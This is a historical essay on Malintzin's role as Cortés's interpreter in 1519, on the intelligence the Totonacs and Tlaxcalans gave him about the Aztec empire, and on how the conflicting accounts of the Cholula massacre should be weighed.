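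The Mexica depended entirely on interpreters who belonged to Cortés's party. Valdeón quotes the historians Mark Burkholder and Lyman Johnson, who consider this a great political advantage for the Spaniards. Teuhtile had one source of information that did not depend on the interpreters. According to Díaz, he brought painters, who drew Cortés, the ships, the horses, the guns and both interpreters for Moctezuma to see.

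Religious ideas could change in translation even with only one interpreter. In Tabasco, before the Spaniards knew that Malintzin spoke Nahuatl, Cortés had Aguilar explain an image of the Virgin and Child to the chiefs. Díaz del Castillo writes that they liked the "great Teleciguata", their term for a great lady, and asked to keep her. They had understood that the woman in the picture was important, and perhaps little else. Madariaga similarly thinks the Tlaxcalans would have understood the virginity of Mary in terms of their own gods even if both interpreters had explained it perfectly.

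Historians should be wary of the speeches in the chronicles. Inga Clendinnen, a historian of the Aztecs, warned against the "reassuring inverted commas" around Cortés's words, since nobody knows how accurately Malintzin conveyed them. At best, the written speeches record what Cortés remembered saying and hearing in Spanish.

### Dropping the Maya link

A question and its answer needed four translations while Aguilar and Malintzin worked together, and two once she could speak Spanish. The Center for History and New Media describes this change but doesn't date it, and neither do the chroniclers. She must have understood a good deal of Spanish before she could interpret into it, and in that period she could have begun to check Aguilar's Maya against what Cortés had said.

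Aguilar was still with Malintzin when Cortés met Moctezuma in November 1519. Valdeón finds that some historians describe her as the only interpreter in the talks that followed, while others include Aguilar. Anthony Pagden, the translator of Cortés's letters, notes that some soldiers took her for Aguilar's wife, probably because the two were together so much.

Interpreting without Aguilar was faster and left fewer chances for mistranslation, but it removed the one Spaniard who could understand part of what Malintzin said to other people. While Aguilar interpreted, he heard everything she reported to Cortés. Afterwards Cortés had to rely on her alone and could judge her accuracy only by what happened next.

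### Questions, advice and tone

Malintzin also told Cortés how to deal with the people she translated for. Hugh Thomas, a historian of the conquest, cites several witnesses who said that, after God, she was the reason the Spaniards had won New Spain. They added that her knowledge of local customs helped Cortés obtain food. He had several hundred men to feed every day and no supply line, so he needed someone who knew whom to ask and how.

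Malintzin also questioned people on her own initiative. In Díaz's version of the warning at Cholula, she pretends to accept an old woman's offer of safety and asks the woman how, when and where the attack will come. Her grandson claimed that she had exposed both that plot and one during the Honduras expedition, and that she had persuaded Moctezuma to give up his idols. He testified long after her death, when he was seeking rewards for the family's services.

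An interpreter has to decide how strong to make a threat or a compliment. In *The Broken Spears*, a modern collection of Aztec accounts, "the Captain and La Malinche" see some gold, grow angry and ask the Mexica whether this is what they have been wasting their time on. Valdeón points out that nobody can tell whether she shared Cortés's anger or was acting it out for him. Either way, the Mexica heard the anger in her voice, which may help explain why they came to call Cortés himself Malinche.

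In polite Nahuatl, a great lord could express authority in very humble words, so even an interpreter who understood the convention had to choose between translating the words and explaining what they meant. This matters a great deal for Moctezuma's speech of welcome in November 1519, which Cortés reported to the king as a surrender.

### Traitor, victim or survivor

People in Mexico have long called Malintzin a traitor, and *malinchismo* is a common Mexican word for preferring what is foreign. Octavio Paz's 1950 essay portrayed her as the violated mother of the nation. Valdeón finds that translation scholars have often repeated the charge of treachery without checking it. Mona Baker, for example, describes her warning Cortés of ambushes "by her people", and several others introduce her first as his mistress and second as his interpreter.

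The accusation that Malintzin betrayed "her people" fails because she was not Mexica or Cholulan, and nobody in 1519 thought of all the inhabitants of Mexico as one nation. She came from a district on the Gulf coast, and her owners were Maya. Karttunen writes that when the Tabascans handed her over, she had nowhere to flee and nobody to betray. The Mexican historian Luis Barjau adds that there was no such country, only rival kingdoms.

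Wood finds a much earlier use of the word "traitor." In 1560, the second wife of Malintzin's husband and others were fighting over Malintzin's estate, and they tried, with little success, to find witnesses who would call her a traitor. Wood thinks they probably meant that she had worked against the Spaniards, the reverse of the modern charge.

At the other extreme, some writers have portrayed her purely as a victim. Otilia Meza's 1985 biography has her translating under the eyes of people who knew the local language and would have had her tortured for changing a word. As Valdeón says, this makes no sense, because the Spaniards had hardly anyone else who knew the language and could not risk losing her.

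Townsend's view is more convincing. In Wood's account of the biography, Malintzin begins as a frightened slave who must do as she is told and later works for Cortés with "energy and gusto". Both can be true, since refusing would probably have meant going back to the other enslaved women and being at the disposal of any soldier, while interpreting well gave her protection, authority and eventually property. Townsend also argues that Malintzin could not have stopped the Spaniards even if she had wanted to, because they were unbeatable only with the help of the thousands of indigenous fighters who joined them. Wood asks why, if someone must be blamed for the conquest, nobody blames the Tlaxcalans.

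Wood disagrees with Townsend on two points. She dislikes calling Malintzin Cortés's "mistress", since the word suggests a romance and he may have forced her. She also doubts Townsend's claim that the Mexica writers of the 1550s were hostile to Malintzin. The evidence for it includes a remark about "some woman" hiding gold under her skirt, but the woman may not be Malintzin.

### Was she the architect of the coalition?

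Sadikov credits her with far more power than any of these writers do. He teaches interpreting at the Russian foreign ministry's language school and has interpreted in high-level negotiations. In his view, she created the alliance that destroyed the Aztec empire and was Cortés's chief, and only, intelligence officer.

Sadikov concludes that Malintzin conducted the negotiations while Cortés set the general aim. He argues that Cortés knew nothing of the empire's politics and had to learn them from her. She could shape what each side heard, because no one else understood both. Spies and villagers gave their news in Nahuatl, so all of it reached Cortés through her. Interpreting through two people normally slows negotiations, and Aguilar's Maya was fit only for village life, yet Cortés won over one people after another very quickly.

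The points about Malintzin's freedom and her control over information are sound, at least for 1519, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Two sides that want an alliance can agree quickly without a brilliant negotiator, and Sadikov himself says that both sides wanted one. An interpreter who translates every report has great influence over what a commander believes, but that does not mean she chose the spies or set the strategy. Cortés himself wrote in a letter that Tlaxcalan lords warned him about Cholula. They needed her to translate the warning, but they had their own reasons for giving it.

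Sadikov's evidence for Malintzin's plan is a speech he wrote for her. In it she tells Cortés to promise the Maya anything, get ten or twenty thousand warriors from them and move on to the Tlaxcalans and Totonacs, for whom war with the Aztecs is a matter of life and death. He calls the reconstruction a hypothesis and does not vouch for the wording, but he regards the consequences as sufficient evidence.

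Those consequences include a military alliance with the Maya of Tabasco that none of the early accounts describes. In Díaz del Castillo's account, their chiefs declare themselves vassals of the emperor and come to see the fleet off. Sadikov also says that Malintzin prepared Cortés for talks with the Maya, but Aguilar could conduct those without her, and the Spaniards had not yet noticed that she spoke Nahuatl. He says Cortés disabled his ships in Tabasco, although they carried him on to San Juan de Ulúa. His account of Cholula leaves out the massacre.

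Two other parts of the hypothesis are equally weak. Sadikov thinks Malintzin persuaded Moctezuma that the Spaniards were sons of the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east. Historians now find little evidence that the Mexica seriously took the Spaniards for gods, and the legend that Quetzalcoatl had returned as Cortés took shape in writing only after the conquest. Sadikov also suggests that she got rid of Aguilar because he was a rival and an unwanted witness. The only support for this is that the chroniclers mention Aguilar less often over time, as one would expect once she had learned Spanish.

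Another difficulty with the secret planning is that she could speak to Cortés only through Aguilar in the spring and summer of 1519, when the alliances began. The historian Ross Hassig makes this point about Cholula, where he says she could have told her news only to Aguilar. If she had designed a coalition against the Aztecs, Aguilar would have had to translate the plan, and he doesn't mention one in any of the sources.

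### In Spanish letters and Nahua pictures

Cortés mentions Malintzin twice in his letters to the king but names her only the second time, in the Fifth Letter of 1526, as Marina, without "doña". Valdeón thinks he did not want to admit how much he depended on her, and also could not have acknowledged her as his concubine.

Nahua artists and writers put Malintzin at the centre. One picture in the Florentine Codex places her on a palace roof between Cortés and a Nahua man standing below, both of whom depend on her. The Codex has parallel texts in Nahuatl and Spanish, and World History Commons' *Dona Marina, Cortes’ Translator* notes that in one chapter the Spanish text explains that she was Cortés's interpreter, knew two languages, and had been seized by the Spaniards in Yucatán. Díaz, however, wrote that she was given to them in Tabasco.

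Tlaxcalan painters gave Malintzin a more warlike part in the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted cloth of about 1552 that shows her amid the fighting for Tenochtitlan. Rogers (2021), in *Malintzin as a Conquistadora and Warrior Woman in the Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, argues that its makers saw her as a powerful conqueror and associated her with the Virgin Mary. The painters were also recording Tlaxcala's part in the victory, so a formidable Malintzin suited their purpose. The pictures don't establish that she fought, and they are better evidence of her reputation among Nahuas a generation later than of what she did in 1521.

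### Later life

After Puertocarrero went back to Spain in 1519, Malintzin lived with Cortés. They had a son, Martín, in 1522. Two years later Cortés took her on his expedition to Honduras and left the boy behind. On the way, at Orizaba, she married Juan Jaramillo, one of Cortés's captains. Gómara claimed that Jaramillo was drunk at the wedding, but Díaz denied it and named a witness. She and Jaramillo had a daughter, María. Malintzin, who had been enslaved herself, also received an *encomienda*, a grant of tribute and forced labour from indigenous people.

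Historians disagree about when Malintzin died. Fitch dates her death to 1551 or 1552 from her children's letters, which cannot be right if her daughter María was already suing over her inheritance in 1542. Flores Farfán places it between her return from Honduras in 1526 and Jaramillo's remarriage, which he dates to 1527. Rutgers University's *Two lovers of language meet across the centuries*, an article on Townsend's research, gives 1529. That date fits better with Wood's statement that María was three when her mother died, since María's parents married only in 1524. If Malintzin was about fifteen when the Tabascans gave her to Cortés, as Flores Farfán estimates, she died in her twenties.

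Cortés took Martín to Spain when he was six. The boy became a page to the future king, and the pope declared him legitimate. María grew up in Mexico with her father and his new Spanish wife, learned to sign her name and forgot her Nahuatl.

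## What the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans told Cortés about the Aztec empire

After Easter 1519, Moctezuma's people brought food to the Spanish camp at San Juan de Ulúa for a time. One morning they were all gone, and the Spaniards expected an attack. Soon afterwards, Bernal Díaz del Castillo was on sentry duty when five men came along the beach, with blue-speckled stones or thin plates of gold set in their lower lips. According to the 1844 translation of his history at Project Gutenberg, he took them to Cortés, whom they greeted as "Lopelucio", their word for a great lord. Neither Aguilar nor Malintzin understood their language.

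Malintzin asked whether any of the Totonacs was an interpreter, and two answered that they knew Nahuatl. HistoricalMX's *Hernán Cortés's translator Malintzin* suggests that she asked because she knew the Totonacs paid tribute to Moctezuma. Díaz doesn't give her reasons, but the guess is sensible. Adding a Totonac to the chain of Malintzin and Aguilar meant that a question and its answer needed six translations instead of four. The new interpreter was also translating for his own side, so he had an interest in how their words sounded.

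The five men said that their ruler wanted to know who the strangers were, and that he would have sent them earlier if the Mexica had not been in the camp. They knew that the Mexica had left three days before, so the Totonacs had evidently been watching. Cortés learned from them that Moctezuma had enemies, and he promised to visit their ruler soon.

### The tribute collectors

The Totonac ruler of Cempoala was so fat that Díaz calls him only the fat cacique, *cacique* being the Spaniards' word for a chief. He told Cortés that Moctezuma had recently conquered him, had taken his gold ornaments, and ruled so harshly that he dared not do anything without orders. He complained again at Quiahuiztlan, a hill town a day or two away, where the local lords joined in. They said that Moctezuma demanded many of their sons and daughters every year, sacrificed some, and put the rest to work in his household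 and fields. They also said that his tribute collectors raped their wives and daughters, and that more than thirty Totonac towns suffered in the same way.

The Totonac lords wanted armed help against Moctezuma, so they had good reason to make his rule sound as bad as possible, but Cortés saw some of the evidence for himself. While the lords were still talking, someone announced that five of Moctezuma's tribute collectors had arrived. The lords turned pale, left Cortés and hurried off to have rooms cleared and chocolate served for them. The collectors walked past the Spaniards without a word, each carrying a hooked stick and followed by a slave with a fan.

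Cortés asked his interpreters what was happening. In *Díaz del Castillo Reports on Usefulness of Doña Marina* (2004), another translation of Díaz del Castillo's account, Malintzin "understood everything very well." She told Cortés that the Aztec tribute collectors had rebuked the Totonac lords for receiving the Spaniards without permission and had demanded twenty men and women for sacrifice. Cortés then questioned the lords, who said the same. Since Malintzin also interpreted their answer, it was a weak check on her first report.

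Cortés told the lords to arrest the collectors. The idea terrified them, and he argued for a long time before they agreed. They fastened the five men to long poles by collars around the neck, and whipped one who resisted. Cortés told the lords to pay no more tribute and to spread the news to their allies. They wanted to sacrifice the prisoners so that nobody could report to Moctezuma, but Cortés refused and set his own guards over them.

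Around midnight Cortés had the guards secretly bring him two of the five. He asked them who they were and why they were prisoners, pretending not to know. They answered that the Totonac lords had seized them with his connivance. Cortés denied it, gave them food, and told them to assure Moctezuma of his friendship. Six sailors then rowed them along the coast to a point beyond Cempoalan territory. In the morning Cortés pretended to be furious about the escape and moved the other three to his ships, supposedly to guard them better. The prisoners presumably spoke Nahuatl, so he could question them without a Totonac present, and the lords apparently never learned who had let the men go.

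According to Díaz, Moctezuma was preparing to send an army when the two collectors reached him, and he sent two nephews with gold and cloth instead. Díaz could only have guessed why. The nephews thanked Cortés for freeing the collectors but complained that the Totonacs had rebelled because he was protecting them, so Cortés had not deceived Moctezuma about his part in the revolt. Cortés handed over the other three prisoners and said that the towns could not serve two masters. The Totonacs, who knew nothing of the midnight conversation, concluded that even Moctezuma was afraid of the Spaniards.

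In the Second Letter, Cortés writes only that the Totonacs hated Moctezuma's tyranny and asked for protection, and he does not mention the collectors. He may have preferred not to tell a king that he had incited another ruler's subjects to revolt and then lied to both sides. The details of the trick therefore come largely from Díaz, who liked stories of his captain's cunning.

By then the Totonac lords could hardly return to Moctezuma's side. They promised Cortés all their warriors, and the notary Diego de Godoy drew up a document making them vassals of the emperor Charles. Later, when Cortés threatened to pull down the idols at Cempoala and the lords called out their men, Malintzin reminded them that Moctezuma's army might attack them at any moment.

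### Cempoala's false report

The fat cacique soon tried to use his new protector. He told Cortés that a force of Mexica was destroying crops from Tzinpantzinco, a fortified town two days' march away, and asked him to drive them out. Cortés seems to have made no inquiries. He marched with four hundred Spaniards and fourteen horses, and two thousand Cempoalan warriors joined him on the way.

Eight nobles and several priests came out of the town in tears and asked Cortés why he wanted to kill them. They said that a Mexica garrison usually lived there but had gone home on hearing of the collectors' arrest. They also said that the Cempoalans had an old boundary quarrel with them and had come to rob them under Spanish protection. Cortés sent men to stop the Cempoalans, who were already looting.

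The Cempoalans' story was half true, which made it believable. Cortés discovered the lie only because its victims, the people of Tzinpantzinco, reached him before the fighting started. He made the Cempoalans return what they had taken and reconciled the two towns, so he gained new vassals despite the false report. The people of Tzinpantzinco were enemies of Cempoala and had just exposed its lie, yet they made the same complaints about Moctezuma. They may have been telling Cortés what he wanted to hear, since he had arrested Moctezuma's tribute collectors, but they hadn't coordinated their account with the Cempoalans.

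The fat cacique and his allies then offered eight of their daughters and nieces to Cortés and his officers. Díaz says they wanted the Spaniards to stay permanently because they feared Moctezuma's revenge.

### Choosing a road

Cortés set out for the interior in mid-August with forty of Cempoala's best warriors and two hundred porters. He also took several leading Totonacs as guides, advisers and hostages. He told the king that he brought them "for the better security" of the Spaniards he was leaving on the coast.

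In the mountain valley of Xocotlan, Cortés met its lord, Olintecle, a subject of Moctezuma who was worried about feeding strangers without permission. Cortés's letter seems to describe the same man. When asked whether he was a subject of Moctezuma, he replied in astonishment, "Who is not a subject of Muteczuma?" He refused to give any gold without orders. In Díaz's version, Olintecle explained that Tenochtitlan stood in water and was reached by three causeways, each with four or five gaps crossed by wooden bridges. If the defenders removed the bridges, nobody could get in. He probably wanted to impress the Spaniards or put them off, but Díaz says the description made the soldiers keener to go.

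When Cortés asked for the best road, Olintecle recommended the one through Cholula. The Cempoalans objected that the Cholulans were treacherous and that Moctezuma kept a strong garrison there. They preferred the road through Tlaxcala, whose people were their friends and Moctezuma's mortal enemies. In Cortés's letter, other people of the valley beg him to avoid Tlaxcala and offer to take him through Moctezuma's lands, while the Cempoalans warn that he would never get out of those lands. Each side recommended the road through its own friends, and Cortés had no way to check either side's claims. He writes that he followed the Cempoalans because he had a better opinion of them.

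The Totonacs were right that Tlaxcala and the Mexica were enemies, but wrong that the Tlaxcalans would welcome Cortés. The Tlaxcalans imprisoned the messengers he had sent ahead. Because he was bringing warriors from Cempoala and Xocotlan, which paid tribute to Moctezuma, they took the expedition for a Mexica trick.

### The war in Tlaxcala

The fighting began at the start of September 1519, when a small party of Tlaxcalans killed two horses. Messengers came to say that their lords had known nothing of it. The next day a large army attacked, and the day after that another assaulted the Spanish camp. Cortés puts the first army at more than 100,000 men and the second at more than 149,000, but these figures are not credible. He also says that he came out of the first battle unhurt. Between the battles he raided and burned towns. His men were sick and exhausted, and he overheard some of them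 call him mad.

During a lull, about fifty Tlaxcalans brought food to the camp and looked closely at the entrances and huts. The Cempoalans noticed that they stayed too long. Two old men from a nearby town had also told the Cempoalans that Xicotencatl the younger, the Tlaxcalan commander, was planning a surprise attack. The Cempoalans had at first laughed this off as boasting, but now they told Malintzin, who told Cortés. His own account of the episode omits her and has the Cempoalans tell him directly.

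Cortés took one of the visitors aside, threatened him, and got a confession that the Tlaxcalan army would attack that night. He then questioned five or six others separately, and they gave almost the same answer. Separate questioning was his best method of checking information, although men under threat may agree with whatever the questioner seems to expect. Both accounts of what followed support the confessions. Cortés says the army came down after dark and fled when his cavalry charged. Díaz says Xicotencatl was about to march when his spies came back mutilated and he lost heart. Cortés says he cut off the hands of all fifty visitors, but Díaz says only seventeen were mutilated, some of whom lost just their thumbs.

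The Tlaxcalans then asked for peace. They blamed the first attack on the Otomi, a mountain people, and said they had taken the Spaniards for Moctezuma's friends. The excuse about the Otomi was convenient, and Cortés reminded them of how often they had attacked him since. But their claim about Moctezuma is believable, since the Tlaxcalans had made the same accusation to the imprisoned Cempoalan messengers, when they had no reason to make excuses. The Spaniards entered the city of Tlaxcala on 23 September.

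### What the Tlaxcalans reported

Xicotencatl the younger told Cortés that his people had never had a master. He said Moctezuma had surrounded them and cut them off from salt and cotton, but they would rather do without than submit. The Tlaxcalans wanted an ally strong enough to end the blockade and the raids.

Cortés questioned two Tlaxcalan rulers about Mexico while he was staying in their city. Xicotencatl the elder, the commander's blind father, gave most of the answers, and Maxixcatzin helped. Díaz reports that they said Moctezuma sent 100,000 men when he wanted to take a large town, and that he kept strong garrisons everywhere. They described the lake, the causeways with their removable bridges, and the houses, which had parapets and could be defended from the roof. They said drinking water came from the spring at Chapultepec, partly through pipes and partly in canoes, from which sellers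 supplied the houses.

Cortés then asked the Tlaxcalans how they had held out against such armies. They said they always got some warning of an attack and had help from the neighbouring people of Huejotzingo. They added that Moctezuma's conquered subjects hated him and fought without much spirit when he forced them into his army. This was more useful to Cortés than the information about the bridges, because it meant that other provinces might desert. The Tlaxcalans' explanation of their survival flatters them, and Gómara heard another that flatters the Mexica, which was that they could have conquered Tlaxcala but kept it as a source of captives and a training ground for young warriors.

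Cortés heard all this through the interpreters, but the Tlaxcalans also showed him large painted cloths of *nequen*, or agave fibre, depicting their battles and how the Mexica fought. He could look at the cloths himself, though he still needed someone to identify the people in them, and the paintings showed only Tlaxcala's side.

The rulers also said that giants had once lived in the country, and showed the Spaniards a thigh bone as long as Díaz was tall. The Spaniards were convinced, though the bone probably came from a mammoth or a similar animal. Another tradition held that people from the direction of the sunrise would one day come and rule the land. Cortés replied that he came from there. The prophecy served the interests of both the rulers and the Spaniards, and Díaz wrote it down only decades later.

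### What Cortés could check

Díaz reports that Olintecle and the Tlaxcalans, who were on opposite sides, agreed about the causeways and bridges of Tenochtitlan. Their agreement may not show that the intelligence was good, because Díaz is the source for both descriptions, and he later fought on those causeways and may have filled in what he remembered hearing. In his own pages on Tlaxcala, Cortés describes the blockade, the market and the government, which he compares to that of Venice because no single person ruled, but he does not mention the defences of the Mexica capital.

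Cortés sent Pedro de Alvarado and Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia ahead to inspect Tenochtitlan and its fortifications, but the soldiers thought this reckless and he called them back. Another party went up the volcano Popocatépetl and saw the city and its lake from a distance. Díaz says that Diego de Ordás reached the crater while the army was in Tlaxcala. Cortés places the climb after Cholula and says that snow stopped the ten climbers short of the top, but that they found a road between the mountains that Moctezuma's envoys had not mentioned. The envoys admitted that it was shorter and said they had left it out because it crossed Huejotzingo, where their enemies lived. The Tlaxcalans had wanted Cortés to go through Huejotzingo from the start because its people were their allies.

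Cortés had to take on trust what he was told about the size of Moctezuma's armies and how willingly Moctezuma's subjects would fight. He also had to judge warnings from the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans about each other's intentions. Moctezuma's envoys, who were in the camp when Tlaxcala made peace, told Cortés that the Tlaxcalans were luring him into their city to kill him, and later that the Tlaxcalans were so poor they would murder him for his gold. The Tlaxcalans told him that Mexica gifts and promises always concealed treachery, and that in battle he should spare neither the young nor the old. Cortés delayed his visit to Tlaxcala's city for six days, partly to see what the Tlaxcalans would do, and nothing happened. He wrote to the king that the discord pleased him, and that he thanked each side privately and let each think he trusted it more.

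### Who was using whom

Sadikov describes the march on Tenochtitlan as just another episode in an almost continuous series of wars between the Aztecs and the peoples who resisted them. In this account, the Spaniards held the coalition against the Aztecs together.

Within weeks of allying with Cortés, Cempoala tried to turn him against a neighbour. On the march, the Cempoalans told Olintecle that the Spaniards could read his thoughts and that he had better give them presents. The Tlaxcalan lords said that they were offering their daughters partly to get help against the Mexica. When Cortés proposed peace with Moctezuma so that Tlaxcala could have salt and cotton again, Xicotencatl the elder said that a treaty with the Mexica was a mere formality. He wanted the war to go on, and his information encouraged Cortés to fight it.

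The Spaniards found no coalition against the Aztecs when they landed. The Totonacs had submitted to Moctezuma and were too frightened to seize five of his tax collectors until Cortés persuaded them to. Tlaxcala was defending itself against the Aztecs, and it joined Cortés only after he had beaten its army and burned its towns. Cortés also had an advantage over his informants, because he heard what each of them said and they usually heard only what he chose to tell them. They did use him, but in 1519 he gained more from the exchange, and they influenced whom he distrusted more than what he did.

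Moctezuma's envoys recommended the road through Cholula, and the Tlaxcalans were dismayed when Cortés agreed. He wanted the city's plentiful food and thought he could communicate with Moctezuma more easily from there. The Tlaxcalans then offered him an army, of 10,000 men according to Díaz and 100,000 according to Cortés. Cortés did not want to arrive with so many, and kept 2,000 by Díaz's count or five or six thousand by his own. The Tlaxcalans had an old grudge against Cholula, which they blamed for the worst defeat they had ever suffered.

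## The warning at Cholula

Before Cortés left Tlaxcala in October 1519, its nobles begged him not to go to Cholula, according to his letter to the king, although Fitch (2004) titles the passage *Tlaxcalans Urge Cortes to Visit Cholula*. They said that Moctezuma had posted 50,000 men two leagues from the city. The Cholulans had closed the usual road and made another, full of pits and hidden stakes to cripple the horses, and had blocked streets and heaped stones on their flat roofs. As proof, the Tlaxcalans pointed out that no Cholulan noble had come to see him. Cortés sent for the nobles, but only two or three men of no importance came, saying that their lords were ill. The Tlaxcalans called this a farce. Cortés gave the lords three days to come and submit to the king, and threatened to destroy them as rebels if they did not.

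Cholula had some 30,000 to 50,000 inhabitants and a great temple of the god Quetzalcoatl, where nobles from all over the highlands came to have their authority confirmed. A few days after Cortés arrived, he and his allies killed thousands of its people. The archaeologist Geoffrey McCafferty, writing in Elementos (2016), counts at least eleven colonial written accounts of the massacre. They differ on how long it lasted, how many died and whether the Cholulans had provoked it.

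### The Spanish version

In the excerpt from his letter on World History Commons, Cortés writes that priests came out with trumpets, drums and singing to lead him to good quarters. On the way he saw a closed road, blocked streets, stones on the roofs and some holes, "though not many". New messengers from Moctezuma arrived, spoke to the envoys travelling with Cortés, told him almost nothing and left. Over three days the food got worse and the lords hardly ever came.

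A Cholulan woman told Malintzin that many of Moctezuma's men were close by. The townspeople had sent away their families and belongings and were about to kill all the Spaniards, she said, and Malintzin could shelter with her. Malintzin told Aguilar, who told Cortés. Cortés secretly seized a passing man, questioned him and got the same story. He called some of the lords to a room, tied them up, rode out and had a gun fired as the signal to attack. He claims that his men killed more than 3,000 people in two hours, and that he fought through the city for at least five hours with the help of some 5,000 Tlaxcalans and 400 Cempoalans.

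Díaz's account, as given in Fitch's *Cholulans and Mexicas Plot to Defeat Spaniards* (2004), includes more informants. The Cholulans fed the Spaniards well for two days, then brought only firewood and water. Cortés gave two priests from the great temple a green stone each, and one of them fetched the frightened lords. Their chief, hardly able to speak, admitted that Moctezuma had ordered them not to give the Spaniards food. While they talked, three Cempoalans told Cortés privately that they had uncovered a pit full of sharpened stakes. Eight Tlaxcalans reported that the Cholulans had sacrificed seven people, five of them children, and that women and children were leaving the city. Cortés told the lords that he would leave the next morning and asked for two thousand warriors as an escort.

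Cortés then sent Malintzin back to the two priests with more green stones. They told him that Moctezuma changed his mind every day about whether to welcome the Spaniards or stop them. Most recently his gods had advised him to kill the Spaniards in Cholula or have them sent to him bound, and he had sent 20,000 warriors, half of whom were already in the city.

In Fitch's *An Old Woman Warns Dona Marina of the Plot to Kill the Spaniards* (2004), the last warning came from an old woman, a captain's wife who wanted Malintzin, who was young, pretty and rich, to marry her son. Malintzin pretended to agree, said she needed time to collect her clothes and jewels, and asked how the woman knew about such a secret plan. The woman said her husband had told her, and that Moctezuma had sent him a gilded drum. Malintzin went straight to Cortés, who questioned the woman himself and put her under guard.

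The next morning, Malintzin translated Cortés's accusations for the lords in the courtyard (Fitch 2004, extract titled *Spaniards Attack Cholulans*). He listed the barricades, the holes and the missing families, and even the pots of salt, peppers and tomatoes in which they meant to cook the Spaniards. Díaz says the lords admitted it all but blamed orders from Moctezuma's ambassadors. Cortés answered that royal law required him to punish treason, and gave the signal to attack.

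### What the questioning could prove

Cortés had exposed the Tlaxcalan spies in September by questioning them separately. He seems to have thought he was making the same check at Cholula, but it was much weaker. Every Cholulan he questioned had to speak to him through Malintzin and then Aguilar. In Díaz's account, Malintzin had already translated the priests' story when the old woman told her "neither more nor less" than they had. If Malintzin filled the gaps in a rambling answer with what she already knew, Aguilar could not have noticed. Nothing suggests that she invented the reports, but the priests and the old woman are less independent as witnesses than they appear.

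Cortés also expected a particular answer, since he had brought the Tlaxcalans' list with him. A man pulled off the street by armed foreigners and asked about Moctezuma's army may find it safest to say yes. The lords confessed only after Cortés had recited the whole plot to them, with soldiers at the gate. Díaz was struck by how eagerly the Cholulan warriors turned up that morning, but in his own account they came because Cortés had asked for them.

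Díaz's dialogue between the two women must come from Malintzin, camp gossip or his own imagination. He also writes that Cortés ordered Aguilar to send the two helpful priests home, which Aguilar could not have done without Malintzin to interpret. The error is small, but it casts doubt on his account of who said what to whom.

### The other accounts

Andrés de Tapia, one of Cortés's officers, also describes an ambush instigated by the Mexica. In McCafferty's summary, Tapia adds that armed warriors came to the courtyard instead of the porters the Spaniards expected, and that the killing lasted two days. Tapia could see the armed men for himself, but like everyone else he learned of the plot through the interpreters. McCafferty thinks Tapia copied from Gómara because some passages are identical. But McCafferty dates Tapia's account to 1540 and Gómara's to 1552, so Gómara more likely copied Tapia,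 and the points on which they agree probably come from a single witness.

Two other Spaniards who were there did not report a plot. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a captain, testified at the Crown's inquiry into Cortés's conduct that the Cholulans had treated the Spaniards well, that there was no evidence of an ambush, and that he had received no warning before the attack. McCafferty suspects him of trying to discredit Cortés. Francisco de Aguilar, a soldier who later became a friar, is harder to dismiss because he excuses Cortés. He remembered growing hostility but mentioned no preparations for war. He said the Cholulans stopped bringing wood and water, though Díaz says they did bring them, and that the captains pressed Cortés, against his own judgement, to kill the people who supplied the camp.

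The Nahua account of the massacre in the Florentine Codex mentions neither a plot nor an interpreter. In the chapter, which Fitch (2004) titles *Mexica Account of Cholula Massacre*, the Tlaxcalans, who hated Cholula, tell the Spaniards that its people are evil and are friends of the Mexica. The Spaniards go there, call the nobles and townsmen into the temple courtyard, block the exits and kill the unarmed crowd without warning. This version comes from old men of Tlatelolco who had not been in Cholula. They remembered that messengers constantly brought Moctezuma news, and their account probably goes back to such reports. A messenger could describe the blocked exits and the dead, but would hardly have known what Cortés had heard in private. The chapter also omits the days the Spaniards spent in the city before the attack.

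Bartolomé de las Casas, who was not at Cholula, published the harshest version in 1552. He argued that the Spaniards had planned the massacre to spread fear, and that they began by killing the porters who had come to carry their supplies. He could have heard this from Spanish veterans, without a Nahuatl interpreter. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxóchitl, a noble of Texcoco who wrote in the early seventeenth century, also describes an act of terror. In McCafferty's summary, Cortés made an example of Cholula because Moctezuma's ambassadors had angered him, while in Memórica's, the Spaniards acted after discovering that the Cholulans meant to abandon their city.

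| Account | Where its information about the Cholulans came from | Dead |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés | Tlaxcalans, a Cholulan woman and one man, through Malintzin and Aguilar | More than 3,000 |
| Díaz | Two priests, the woman, the lords and the allies, through the same interpreters | "Many" |
| Andrés de Tapia | His own observation, and what the interpreters had told Cortés | No figure |
| Vázquez de Tapia | His own observation | 4,500 |
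| Francisco de Aguilar | His own observation | 2,000 |
| Florentine Codex | Memories of old men in Tlatelolco, in Nahuatl | No figure |
| Las Casas | Other people's reports | 6,000 |

Gómara's death toll is almost double that of Cortés, and Ixtlilxóchitl gives more than 5,000. Nobody is known to have counted the dead, and the higher totals may include people the Tlaxcalans killed while plundering the city.

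In the early 1970s archaeologists dug up 671 skeletons in the courtyard of Cholula's friary, close to where the temple of Quetzalcoatl probably stood. Some had no heads or limbs, and some had cuts from a sharp blade. McCafferty thinks many of them were victims of the massacre, and since 256 were children, he doubts that families had left the city or that the Spaniards had spared them. But the dead lay on their backs, as in Christian burials, a custom the Cholulans had no reason to follow in 1519. The excavators also estimated that the whole cemetery might hold 27,000 people, far too many for the massacre. The epidemic of 1545–1548 probably killed most of the people buried there. The graves could help show who was in the city on the morning of the massacre only if someone could date the skeletons with blade cuts separately.

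### A plot, a trick, a pretext or a mistake

The case for a real plot rests on the confessions and on the defences that Cortés saw for himself. The plot also required a hidden Mexica army, and this is the weakest part of the case. McCafferty finds no evidence of such an army beyond the rumours, and no Mexica force came to help the Cholulans. He also points out that the only evidence for an alliance between Cholula and the Mexica comes from accounts of the massacre. Mexica chroniclers put Cholula on Tlaxcala's side in the flower wars, battles fought to take captives for sacrifice. Cholula may have recently changed sides or been divided. The seventeenth-century friar Juan de Torquemada says that three of its six districts favoured the Mexica. A Mexica source describing orders to Cholula or the march of the hidden army would strongly support the case for a plot.

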